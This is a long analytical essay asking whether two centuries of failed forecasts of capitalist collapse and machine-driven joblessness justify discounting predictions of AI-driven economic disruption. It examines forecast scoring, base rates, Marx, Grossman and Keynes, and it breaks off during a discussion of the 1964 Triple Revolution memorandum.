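# What failed forecasts of economic collapse teach about forecasting AI-driven disruption

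## The argument from failed forecasts, and the terms it needs

People have been predicting economic collapse under industrial capitalism since the early nineteenth century. Some of their predictions are breakdown forecasts, which predict that capitalism will end because of forces it produces itself. Others concern technological unemployment, which is joblessness that arises when machines replace labour faster than people find new uses for it. The economist John Maynard Keynes defined the term similarly in a 1930 essay, which The Washington Times (2026) quoted in a January article on AI. So far capitalism has not ended, and machines have not left most people without work. *The jobs apocalypse* (The Economist, 2026) reports that unemployment across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, is about 5%, and that the share of working-age people with a job keeps reaching record highs.

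Artificial intelligence has brought a new round of such predictions. An AI disruption forecast is a prediction that AI will cause mass job loss, a collapse of wages or demand, or a sharp break in economic growth. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 10–20%. In July 2026, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's possible economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

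Many commentators reply by pointing to the older predictions. The R Street Institute's *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn't*, from an American think tank that favours light regulation, opens with newspaper headlines of 2015 and 2016 that announced a world without work, and notes that the sky never fell. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise recommends history as a guide to what feels unprecedented. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

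1. For two centuries people have repeatedly forecast the collapse of capitalism or mass joblessness caused by machines.
2. Those forecasts failed.
3. AI disruption forecasts belong to the same class.
4. So AI disruption forecasts deserve a low probability.

Each step needs its own test. The first two are claims about history, and they are less clear-cut than they seem because some of the old forecasts came true for some workers or for a time. The third depends on how closely AI resembles earlier machines. The fourth is a logical inference, which could fail even if the other three steps are true.

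The argument often appears in a much weaker form. The blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, rebutted a version that rests on a single case: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out fine, therefore AI will turn out fine. One needless worry proves nothing, because everyone already knew that some worries are needless. The numbered version is better because it appeals to a whole class of forecasts, but for the same reason anyone who uses it should describe fairly what that class contains.

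### Four things that "collapse" can mean

Step 1 lumps together predictions of quite different events. The largest is the end of an economic system, when private ownership and wage labour give way to some other arrangement. Breakdown forecasts predict this change, but a country can go through a terrible slump without it.

In lasting mass unemployment, the system survives, but a large share of the people who want work cannot find it, year after year. A recession also puts people out of work, but output and employment later recover. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, US unemployment stayed above 7% for several years before falling.

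Stagnant wages for some groups are the mildest of the four outcomes, at least from a distance. Most people keep working, but some of them stop sharing in growth. The Economist notes that British wages barely rose after inflation between 1790 and 1840, while unemployment generally remained modest.

The four can overlap. According to The Economist, almost all the routine jobs that America has lost disappeared during recessions, so displacement by machines (the loss of work when machines take over people's tasks) may at first look like an ordinary downturn. We can tell the two apart by whether the jobs come back.

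The unemployment rate can stay low even when far fewer people work, so a scorer who checks only that rate can misjudge a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists forecast an unemployment rate of only 6% if AI progressed very rapidly, with systems that outperformed all humans at many tasks by 2030. Yet in the same scenario they expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and they attributed about half of the decline to AI. The two figures are compatible because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. A prediction of "mass unemployment" would score badly in that world, though a prediction that far fewer people would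 work would score rather well.

*Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports a similar split. Its forecasters expect unemployment among four-year college graduates to double to 12% by 2035, while household finances hold steady or improve at every income level. Whether that counts as a collapse depends on how the term is defined. Without an agreed definition, someone who predicted the end of capitalism can claim any deep recession as vindication, and a sceptic can cite capitalism's survival as though it refuted a prediction about wages.

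### When a forecast counts as failed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring experts' predictions. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that prominent pundits make dramatic claims without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can check them. In forecasting tournaments, people instead have to assign explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined periods.

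To be scored, a forecast of economic upheaval needs a claim (what will happen), a threshold (how much), a date (by when) and a mechanism (why). The R Street Institute recounts a 2016 bet that has all four. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick bet the economist Rob Seamans that robots would take half the jobs in the warehouse and storage industry within ten years. Mollick expected employment there to fall to 450,000. It is now about 1.8 million, and he lost the bet.

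People tend to forget that a forecast's mechanism matters. If a trade war had cut warehouse employment to 450,000, Mollick would have had the right number for the wrong reason, and the result would have been little evidence about robots. Bets on the overall unemployment rate have the same weakness. The wager in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025) is on whether US unemployment in 2027 stays below 8%, and one commenter pointed out that a recession unrelated to AI could decide it. Even so, a crude indicator is better than none. In a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029. He chose measures such as unemployment and GDP because people can redefine terms like "the Singularity" after the fact.

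A forecast that states its mechanism is also easier to dispute before its date arrives. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reduces the dispute over AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. A forecast of mass joblessness depends on reliable AI arriving soon and job creation being weak, so evidence against either condition counts against the forecast.

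Once its date has passed, a yes-or-no prediction belongs in one of four categories, depending on whether the event was predicted and whether it happened. Meteorologists routinely sort forecasts this way, and one of their oldest examples dates from March 1884, when John Finley, an American army sergeant, began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions east of the Rocky Mountains. The counts below come from *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page by CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre.

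| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | Hit: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | Miss: 23 | Correct all-clear: 2,680 |

A false alarm is a forecast of an event that did not occur by the stated date. A miss is an event that occurred without the forecaster having predicted it. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic soon pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

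That critic's point applies to complacent forecasters as well as alarmed ones. Another Astral Codex Ten essay imagines a security guard who decides that every noise is the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it could do the same job. People who answer every prediction of upheaval with "the economy will adapt" also have an excellent record, but much of it comes from correctly predicting no upheaval, which is easy when upheaval is rare.

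Misses deserve as much attention as false alarms but usually get less. Alexander's examples are tobacco and lead in petrol, which people worried about too little until after they had done great harm. A list of failed forecasts, however long, contains only false alarms, and how much we can conclude from false alarms alone is a separate problem.

An unexpired forecast, one whose date has not yet passed, belongs in none of the four, because the table's columns record outcomes and the forecast's outcome is not yet known. Commentators often ignore this. The headline of Lichtenberg's July 2026 article, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, called Amodei's prediction of a white-collar "bloodbath" mistaken before the period it covered had ended. The article drew on Anthropic's own economist Peter McCrory, who saw no significant impact of AI on the American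 labour market. His assessment is some evidence against the prediction, but it is too early to score the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's predictions for 2030 and 2050 cannot be scored yet either, however precise they are.

A forecast with no date can never become a false alarm, because its defenders can always ask for more time. Step 2 of the argument is therefore strictly true only of predictions that came with a date or period. A critic can say at most that the others have not come true yet and that they ruled out too little to be very useful.

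*How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes an American intelligence report of 1951 that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When the analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what the phrase meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Using a number removes this vagueness, but a single forecast is still hard to judge. As Tetlock and Gardner point out, a 75% forecast allows a one-in-four chance that the event won't happen. Only a run of forecasts shows whether events given a 75% chance happen about three times in four. So an economist who gives mass unemployment a 10% chance has not raised a false alarm if it never comes.

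### Base rates and reference classes

Step 3 relies on an idea from the psychology of judgment. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, or base-rate data, which concerns how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely heavily on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information even when they have plenty. They had found this habit in both naive and sophisticated subjects in earlier experiments, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*.

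The natural way to estimate when a building project will finish is to go through the plan. It will finish on time if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each of these conditions will probably be met, but the chance that at least one fails may be large, and people underrate it. The alternative is to ask how long similar past projects usually took and start from the answer. Those projects are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. The base rate of an outcome, such as a late finish, is how often it occurred in the reference class.

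The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned this into a procedure in which the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, establishes the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reported that rail projects overran their forecast costs by 44.7% on average, bridges and tunnels by 33.8%, and roads by 20.4%. Even before examining the design, a city that budgets $1 billion for a rail line should therefore expect to pay closer to $1.45 billion. The estimate depends on the class chosen, and a rail line that runs mostly through tunnels could be classed with either rail projects or bridges and tunnels. Choosing a class is much harder for AI than for railways.

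Kahneman and Tversky advised forecasters to start from the base rate and adjust it using what they know about the case. The adjustment should be larger when such knowledge has predicted outcomes well in the past. They acknowledged that this method will hardly ever predict an outcome more extreme than any observed before. But they argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good.

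"Most situations" allows for exceptions, and AI may be one. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are essentially unique and have little or no relevant base-rate data. One of their examples was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. Flyvbjerg conceded that a method based on precedent may fail to predict extreme outcomes outside all precedent. Anyone who uses this method against forecasts of AI disruption has to show that a usable class of precedents exists. Those who call AI unique also have to explain why people who said the same of earlier machines were wrong.

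### How rare the event is, and how reliable the forecasters are

The "low probability" in step 4 can mean how often the event happens or how often the people who predict it are right, and people who make the argument often switch between the two meanings. In Finley's table, a tornado struck in 51 of 2,803 cases, or 1.8%. When Finley forecast a tornado, one struck in 28 cases out of 100. Most of his warnings were false alarms, but a tornado was still about fifteen times as likely when he forecast one as it was on an average occasion, so a resident would have been badly mistaken to ignore him because he was usually wrong.

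The Economist argues that new technology has never spread fast enough to make large numbers of people unemployed for a long time. Since 1300, output per person in the world's most advanced economy of the day has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year, so job destruction has been slow as well. This argument rests on the rarity of mass unemployment, so it would hold even if nobody had ever predicted it. The R Street Institute puts more weight on the unreliability of forecasters. It cites a 2015 prediction by the research firm Gartner that automation would eliminate a third of all jobs within a decade, and argues that journalists, academics and consultants gain from gloomy predictions and face no penalty when they are wrong.

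Suppose that second charge is entirely fair, and the people who predict mass joblessness have no skill at all. Their warnings then carry no information, and a listener should assign whatever probability would have been reasonable without them. That probability might be very low, but the case for a low number would have to rest on the rarity of the event rather than on the bad forecasts. The Economist stresses that AI-driven mass unemployment would be without precedent, but adds that this "does not mean it can never happen at all".

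## Predictions that capitalism would break down

Writers were predicting the end of capitalism before the word was in common use. In the early nineteenth century, the Swiss economist Sismondi argued that every way of organising production eventually becomes intolerable. In *Law of the Accumulation and Breakdown* (1929), the Polish economist Henryk Grossman objected that Sismondi had relied purely on historical analogy and had not analysed how a capitalist economy works. Karl Marx attempted that analysis, and most later breakdown forecasts either extend his argument or try to replace it.

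### Marx's falling rate of profit

In *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 from the manuscripts Marx left at his death, Marx split a firm's capital into two parts. Constant capital, c, pays for machinery and materials. Variable capital, v, pays wages. Marx held that only human labour creates new value, while a machine just passes its own cost on to the product bit by bit. Workers create more value than they receive in wages, and the difference is surplus value, s. The rate of profit is the surplus value divided by everything the owner has laid out:

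r = s / (c + v)

Suppose 100 workers earn £100 a week between them and create £200 of new value, leaving £100 of surplus value. If the owner also spends £50 on machinery and materials (constant capital), the rate of profit is 100/150, or 66.7%. If he then mechanises, keeping the same workers on the same wages, the rate falls to 50% when constant capital reaches £100, 33.3% at £200 and 20% at £400. This happens even though the workers are no less productive and no better paid, because the surplus stays the same while the total outlay grows.

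Owners mechanise anyway because a manufacturer with a new invention can undersell competitors and still make an extra profit until they copy it. Total profit can grow even as the rate of profit falls. In another of Marx's examples, total capital triples from 6 million to 18 million and the rate halves from 33.3% to 16.7%, but total profit rises from 2 million to 3 million. The falling rate mattered to Marx because he thought it held back new firms and led to speculation, overproduction and crises, as he wrote in *Capital Vol. III Part III*.

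By Marx's time, industry had accumulated so much machinery that he found it hard to explain why profit rates had not fallen faster. His chapter on counteracting influences, in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, gives six reasons. Employers can lengthen the working day or speed up the work, and can push wages below their normal level. Machines and materials get cheaper. Unemployed workers are cheap to hire, so some trades keep using a lot of labour and little machinery. Foreign trade brings in cheaper food and materials. Finally, some companies with a lot of machinery, such as railways, pay their investors only modest dividends, and Marx left them out of the general rate of profit.

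Working people harder can raise the rate of profit only so far. The 100 workers create £200 of new value a week, so the owner could not get more than £200 out of them even if they worked for nothing. On £400 of constant capital that is a rate of 50% at most, still below the 66.7% he started with. Cheaper machinery can offset the fall without this limit. If the price of machines drops as fast as factories add them, the value of constant capital does not grow, and the rate of profit need not fall. Marx accepted that this could happen "in isolated cases", but nothing in his arithmetic limits it to such cases.

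In *Technical changes and the rate of profit* (1961), the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio found a different weakness, in how the prediction treats the owner's decision to mechanise. A firm adopts a new technique only if it lowers costs at current prices. Okishio proved that if firms follow this rule and real wages (what pay will buy) stay the same, the general rate of profit cannot fall, and usually rises, once competitors have copied the technique and prices have settled.

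In an imaginary economy that produces only grain, a harvest of 100 tonnes takes 20 tonnes of seed and 60 tonnes of wages. The outlay is 80, the surplus is 20, and the rate of profit is 25%. A new method produces the same harvest with 40 tonnes of seed but half the labour, so wages fall to 30. Seed, the constant capital in this example, has risen from one third of the wage bill to four thirds, which on Marx's reasoning should lower the rate of profit. But the outlay is now 70 and the surplus 30, so the rate has risen to 43%. Growers would not have switched to the new method if it had raised their total outlay.

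Okishio's result depends on wages staying constant. If pay per worker rose by half under the new method, wages would come to 45 and the rate of profit would drop to about 18%. The economist Samuel Bowles therefore stressed that the theorem is compatible with a falling rate of profit. It shows only that new techniques cannot cause the fall by themselves. Real wages have risen greatly since Marx's day, so they may well have squeezed profits. But Marx had called it absurd to explain a falling rate of profit by rising wages, except in unusual cases. Some Marxists calculate values differently and reject the theorem. Those who accept it are left with a version of Marx's law that depends on rising wages.

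Marxists also dispute whether Marx forecast a breakdown at all. He did write that, without counteracting tendencies, the concentration of capital in fewer and fewer hands "would soon bring about the collapse of capitalist production". But he concluded that the falling rate of profit "acts only as a tendency", with striking effects only in certain circumstances and after long periods. He described crises as momentary, violent solutions that restore the balance for a time. He gave no date for a collapse, and no rate of profit at which the system would stop working.

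### Bernstein's doubts and Grossman's table

By the 1890s many members of Germany's Social Democratic Party, the leading Marxist party in Europe, expected capitalism to collapse fairly soon. Eduard Bernstein, one of the party's best-known writers and a friend of Engels, argued in articles from 1896 onwards and a book in 1899 that the steps supposed to lead to the collapse were not happening. Property owners were becoming more numerous, small and medium-sized firms were surviving alongside the big ones, and workers were winning better conditions through unions and the vote. He also thought that credit, cartels and faster communications had made a general crisis like earlier ones unlikely, at least for some time.

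Bernstein made this case from tax returns and business censuses that his opponents could check, without waiting decades to see whether capitalism survived. His reassurance about crises held up less well. The Great Depression began thirty years after his book appeared, and it would have surprised anyone who took him to mean that severe slumps were over.

His opponents tried to prove that the collapse had to come. Rosa Luxemburg argued that capitalism would run out of outside buyers. The Austrian Marxist Otto Bauer replied to her in 1913 with a table meant to show that a capitalist economy could keep growing and sell everything it made. Bauer started with constant capital of 200,000, which grew by 10% a year because of technical progress, and wages of 100,000, which grew by 5% a year along with the population. Surplus value always equalled wages. Each year the capitalists had to pay for the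 extra machinery and workers out of the surplus, and they lived on the rest.

Bauer worked this out for four years. Grossman kept going. The Dutch Marxist Anton Pannekoek (1934) set out the results in thousands:

| Year | Constant capital | Wages | Surplus value | Needed for growth | Left for capitalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 20 | 1,222 | 253 | 253 | 135 | 118 |
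| 30 | 3,170 | 412 | 412 | 338 | 74 |
| 34 | 4,641 | 500 | 500 | 489 | 11 |
| 35 | 5,106 | 525 | 525 | 536 | −11 |

In Grossman's calculation, the capitalists' income peaks in year 20. By year 35 they have nothing to live on, and the surplus is still too small to pay for the growth Bauer had assumed. Grossman concluded that the system must break down, because owners would have no reason to run firms whose entire surplus went on machines and more workers.

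The year of the breakdown depends on the growth rates. Each year, capitalists keep what is left of surplus value (s) after adding 10% to constant capital (c) and 5% to the wage bill (v). Because s equals v, this is 0.95v − 0.10c, which reaches zero when constant capital is 9.5 times the wage bill. The ratio starts at 2 and grows by just under 5% a year, so it passes 9.5 in year 35. If constant capital grew by 15% a year instead, the shortfall would come in year 14. At 7% it would come in year 103, and at 5%, the same pace as wages, it would never come.

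Pannekoek objected mainly to extending Bauer's assumption of 10% capital growth from four years to decades. The assumption was harmless over four years, but firms can invest only the surplus they have, so capital can't keep growing at 10% once the rate of profit has dropped to 5%. Grossman answered that technical progress requires this growth. Pannekoek pointed out that firms leave dozens of inventions unused when they can't afford them or don't want to make their existing equipment obsolete.

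Grossman had seen part of the problem. He wrote that capitalists would not wait passively for year 35. By year 21 at the latest they would cut wages or invest more slowly, and unemployment would then build up. That is a forecast of stagnation, which is much milder than collapse. Even the unemployment in his table is partly the result of an error. He gave machinery its full 10% increase and took the whole shortfall out of the wage bill, which left 11,509 workers without jobs. Pannekoek divided the shortfall proportionately and got 1,326, rising very slowly afterwards.

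Michael Rednitz, in *Grossman's "Correction" of Marx's Law of the Tendential Fall*, calls part of the result "fully assumption-driven" for another reason. Grossman held prices constant. When the economist Andrew Kliman, whose calculations Rednitz uses, let prices fall as productivity rose, no breakdown year appeared. Marx himself had made this point about cheaper machinery, but Grossman set it aside to simplify.

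Grossman listed his assumptions and called his results provisional. In a letter of June 1931, he described Bauer's scheme as unrealistic and said that he had only wanted to follow it to an absurd conclusion. He added that capitalism would not fall automatically and that workers would have to overthrow it. Yet Pannekoek quotes a passage from the book in which Grossman claimed that the moment of collapse "can be precisely calculated". That moment could be calculated only within the table, and nobody can say which calendar year was the table's year 1.

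Grossman's book, published in the year of the Wall Street crash, had described American speculation in shares and property and four million unemployed. Some readers took the Depression as confirmation of his theory. But he expected the breakdown to come from a shortage of surplus to invest, whereas a passage quoted in IMHO Journal describes the system by then as "awash with money seeking profitable investments". If so, Grossman misidentified the cause of the trouble he rightly expected.

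### Schumpeter and Streeck on decay from success

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter admired capitalism but thought it would not survive. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that its economic success, rather than economic failure, would wear away the institutions protecting it. Large firms would turn innovation into routine work for salaried specialists, leaving entrepreneurs with little to do. Shareholders who owned a small part of a distant company would not fight for it as a family would fight for its own factory. Rising prosperity would also support a large class of intellectuals hostile to capitalism, and few people would care enough to defend it.

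As Schumpeter predicted, big companies built research departments, and scattered shareholders replaced many family owners. But founders went on creating giant firms, and from the 1980s many governments sold off state industries, which is roughly the reverse of what he expected. He had protected himself by remarking that a century is a "short run" in such matters, so by his own standard the forecast won't be late until 2042.

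The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck made a related argument in New Left Review in 2014. He pointed to slower growth, mounting debt and rising inequality in rich countries since the 1970s. Each could make the others worse. Inequality weakens spending and therefore growth, while slow growth makes the rich less willing to share. Debt had made up for some of the missing spending without reviving growth. Streeck thought unions, socialist parties and regulation had once kept capitalism stable by holding markets in check, for example by propping up demand in recessions. With its opponents beaten, he wrote, capitalism was dying "from an overdose of itself".

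He expected a long run of failures in government, finance and public life rather than a crash or a revolution. Each failure was perhaps survivable, but eventually there would be too many to repair. He said we cannot know exactly when or how capitalism will disappear. He also defined capitalism partly by its promise to turn private gain into public benefit, and argued that it could no longer keep that promise. By this definition, capitalism could be over while private firms still employed almost all workers, so it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove him wrong. His smaller observations are easier to check. In 2014 he could foresee inflation only in asset prices, but consumer prices surged across the rich world in 2021 and 2022.

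Streeck knew how often people had declared capitalism dead. He replied that a thing's failure to happen so far does not prove that it never will, which is true, but anyone whose undated prediction has not come true can say the same. His better argument was that circumstances had changed. In the 1930s there were rival programmes for restoring capitalism, whereas after 2008 even central bankers did not know how to return to normal. That is a reason to expect prolonged trouble, but it is much weaker evidence that capitalism would end, since economies can get by for decades without a coherent programme.

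### Collins's forecast and Mann's reply

The American sociologist Randall Collins expected technology to be the main cause of capitalism's breakdown. In a chapter of the 2013 book *Does Capitalism Have a Future?*, he argued that office and professional jobs had absorbed many of the people affected when machines took over much manual work, but that computers were now displacing the middle class as well. He considered five ways capitalism had previously escaped mass unemployment: new kinds of work, new markets abroad, finance, government spending, and longer education. He judged that none of them would be enough this time. He predicted that the crisis would come this century, so the forecast's deadline has not yet passed.

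Michael Mann, a fellow sociologist, replied to Collins the same year in *The end of capitalism?* (2013). Mann presents Collins's argument as being about educated work moving abroad, although the title of Collins's chapter refers to technological displacement. Much of the reply applies whether jobs are lost to other countries or to technology. Mann pointed out that firms create new markets by cultivating new needs, and that families now buy things nobody had dreamt of fifty years earlier. Between 1950 and 2007, the number of jobs worldwide grew about 40% faster than the population, and global unemployment stayed at around 6% from the 1970s. Birth rates in rich countries had also fallen so low that Mann thought those countries might end up short of workers.

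These figures cover the period before the displacement Collins was worried about, so they are weak evidence about whether he was right. Mann agreed with Collins that nothing guarantees enough new jobs to replace the old ones, and added only that nothing guarantees a shortage either. He also conceded that computers, the internet and mobile phones had so far created far fewer jobs than railways, electricity and cars did.

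Mann's argument was stronger when he asked what would happen if Collins turned out to be right about jobs. One possibility was a society in which two-thirds of people have secure, skilled work and a third are excluded from it. Welfare might keep the excluded third quiet, or the state might repress them, and most of the others would vote to keep things as they were. Another possibility was permanently slow growth. Capitalism has survived slow growth before, and Mann put Britain's average during its industrial breakthrough at just above 1% a year. He also noted that modern revolutions have almost never occurred without a major war.

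Mann's own best guess was that around 2050 global capitalism would be growing slowly, with 10–15% of people in a lower class that was casually employed or unemployed. That forecast is only mildly reassuring for someone whose main worry is work.

### Which of these forecasts could fail

Most of these forecasts have a clear mechanism but no date.

| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Mechanism | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
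| Marx | The rate of profit tends to fall | None | Constant capital outgrows wages | Could not fail |
| Grossman | Surplus runs out and the system breaks down | Year 35 of a table, but no calendar year | Investment must keep growing at a fixed rate | Could not fail, but the mechanism is faulty |
| Schumpeter | Socialism replaces capitalism | None | Success erodes supporting institutions | Could not fail |
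| Streeck | Capitalism slowly decays | None | No opposition is left to stabilise it | Could not fail |
| Collins | Mass middle-class joblessness ends capitalism | This century | Computers replace educated workers | Unexpired |
| Mann | Capitalism survives with a lower class of 10–15% | Around 2050 | Slow growth and limited protest | Unexpired |

So none of the six is a false alarm, which is a problem for anyone who cites them as a series of refuted predictions. The best evidence against these forecasts comes from critiques of their reasoning, such as Okishio's and Pannekoek's, which would be just as strong if capitalism had since collapsed for some other reason.

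Revolutionaries abolished capitalism in Russia after 1917 and in China after 1949, in both cases for decades. These revolutions are weak evidence for Marx's mechanism. Mann regards the world wars as necessary causes of both, and both countries had far less machinery per worker than Britain or Germany, where a falling rate of profit should have damaged capitalism first.

### Boldizzoni's diagnosis

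The historian Francesco Boldizzoni looked for a fault that all such forecasters shared. His book *Foretelling the End of Capitalism* (2020) sorts them into four groups, and *The end of capitalism has been just around the corner for centuries* (Lawton, 2020) summarises these. Marx and Luxemburg expected capitalism to implode under its contradictions. John Stuart Mill and Keynes expected it to die off once it had delivered enough prosperity or reached a natural limit. A third group thought technology would make capitalism and socialism converge. The fourth, which included Schumpeter, feared that capitalism's success would corrode its culture.

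In Kaiser-Schatzlein's interview *Always Dying, Yet Never Dead* (2020), Boldizzoni explained what he thought had misled the forecasters. Some wanted capitalism to end and the rest feared it would, but both groups saw the same events as signs of an irreversible crisis. Between the wars, for example, Schumpeter and Keynes both watched governments take over more of the economy, which dismayed Schumpeter and gave Keynes hope. In Boldizzoni's view, the forecasters also underrated how hierarchy and individualism hold capitalism together. Capitalism inherited hierarchy from feudal society and rebuilt it around money. Individualism is the habit of meeting one's needs through contracts and markets instead of through a community. Both took centuries to form and cannot suddenly disappear.

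Hope and fear may explain why people were drawn to these predictions, but not why the predictions failed, since people with strong feelings are sometimes right. To show that feeling caused the errors, Boldizzoni would need to compare these forecasters with less emotional ones, or with equally passionate ones who did better. Bernstein, for example, wanted socialism as his opponents did, but he read the tax returns correctly.

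Hierarchy and individualism do not explain capitalism's survival any better. Feudal society was also hierarchical, and it ended, so hierarchy alone does not ensure that a system survives. Individualism is more specific to capitalism, but testing its importance would require comparing countries where it is strong with countries where it is weak, including those where capitalism fell. Luban (2021) observes in *The long history of forecasting capitalism's demise* that Boldizzoni's forecasters are almost entirely European and American. The book therefore offers little basis for that comparison, and its account mostly describes the societies in which capitalism survived.

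A socialist reviewer in CounterPunch complained that Boldizzoni's reasons are all psychological, and offered some material ones. Early socialists underestimated how far capitalism could adapt and how many concessions workers could win. They overlooked what the leading countries gained from their empires, and they did not expect governments to defend property so forcefully. The reviewer has a cause to promote, but historians can check these explanations against wages, voting laws and budgets. The explanations also fit the errors in the forecasts. Grossman assumed that owners would keep investing at 10% a year until it ruined them, and many of Bernstein's opponents assumed that workers' conditions would not improve. People responded to the pressure and changed the conditions the forecasts depended on. Boldizzoni accepts part of this, since he told Kaiser-Schatzlein that without the forecasts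 nobody would have been prompted to reform capitalism.

The CounterPunch review quotes his own forecast that a new system will emerge over the next few centuries, through a transition so gradual that it will be "barely noticeable". Like most of the predictions he criticises, it has no date by which anyone could show it to be wrong.

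## Predictions that machines would cause mass unemployment

Predictions of technological unemployment are easier to check than predictions that capitalism will end, because governments in rich countries now count the unemployed every month. But several of the best-known predictions were about something other than lasting joblessness.

### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his generation, at first believed that machinery helped everyone by making goods cheaper. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* saying he had been wrong about workers. He wrote that landlords and capitalists still gained, but that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to labourers (quoted in *The New York Review of Books*).

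Ricardo gave the example of an owner with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries that he pays out as wages. In a normal year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages, so he can employ fewer than half as many people. He is no worse off as long as the machine keeps earning him £2,000 a year.

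*Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs*, published by the Cato Institute, recounts how the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say replied to Ricardo that a machine replaces some labour without reducing the amount produced, so society must be better off. Say assumed that the amount produced would not fall, but in Ricardo's example it falls from £15,000 to £7,500, and that is how the workers lose.

Ricardo himself pointed out a better reason for calm, which is that inventions usually arrive gradually and owners can pay for them out of new savings. To make the principle clear, he had assumed that the machine arrives suddenly and that the owner pays for it with money meant for wages. His chapter shows that machinery can harm workers, but he didn't estimate how many or when.

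The economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, writing for the LSE Business Review, found little evidence of widespread, long-term unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. People complained more about long hours and child labour than about lack of work. But it would be unfair to count Ricardo's chapter as a false alarm, because he wrote of workers' "interests", which include their pay, and British wages stagnated for decades.

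### Keynes's three forecasts

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* in 1930, as the Great Depression was beginning. Its separate forecasts of income, working hours and unemployment have differed greatly in accuracy.

In 1930, Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. Income per person in Britain and the United States is already in that range.

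He also thought that people might work only fifteen hours a week by then. According to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, Americans' average annual working hours fell from 2,440 in 1930 to 1,999 in 1964. If they had kept falling at that rate, the average in 2030 would be about 26 hours a week, so Keynes's forecast required a much faster decline. Instead, the decline almost stopped. The forecast has a few years left to run, but the usual full-time week is still more than twice as long as he predicted.

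Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a post on an economics blog, traces the error to an unstated assumption that production would soon satisfy everyone's desires. People content with the housing and medicine of the 1930s could work much less today, but few would accept that standard of living. Some of the gains from higher productivity did go into leisure, mostly for older people. According to an essay in The American Interest on the history of automation fears, an American man who retired at 65 could expect to live about 13 more years in 1960 and can expect 18 today.

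Keynes called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment", so listing him among those who wrongly predicted permanent joblessness misreads him.

### The American automation scare

Computers prompted the next round of warnings. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that automatic machines would cause enough unemployment to make the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". The economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon was badly wrong about how soon machines would be this capable, but he did not expect them to cause mass unemployment, so his forecast should be scored separately from Wiener's.

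For a while the American economy seemed to confirm Wiener's prediction. Unemployment was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and each later boom left it higher than the one before. It rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961, after a ten-month recession, according to a Conversable Economist post. *Time* ran an article called "The Automation Jobless", and President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for retraining several hundred thousand workers.

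On 22 March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum on upheavals in weapons, human rights and production. The signatories were mostly left-wing intellectuals and activists, among them the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student leader Tom Hayden. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, mistakenly describes them as business leaders in *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*.

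"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, dealt mostly with production. It argued that joining computers to self-regulating machines, which it called cybernation, was creating "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. Output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, and the memorandum forecast that this growth would speed up. A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced.

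They also pointed out that unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s and that this figure left out people who had given up looking for work. They estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official number.

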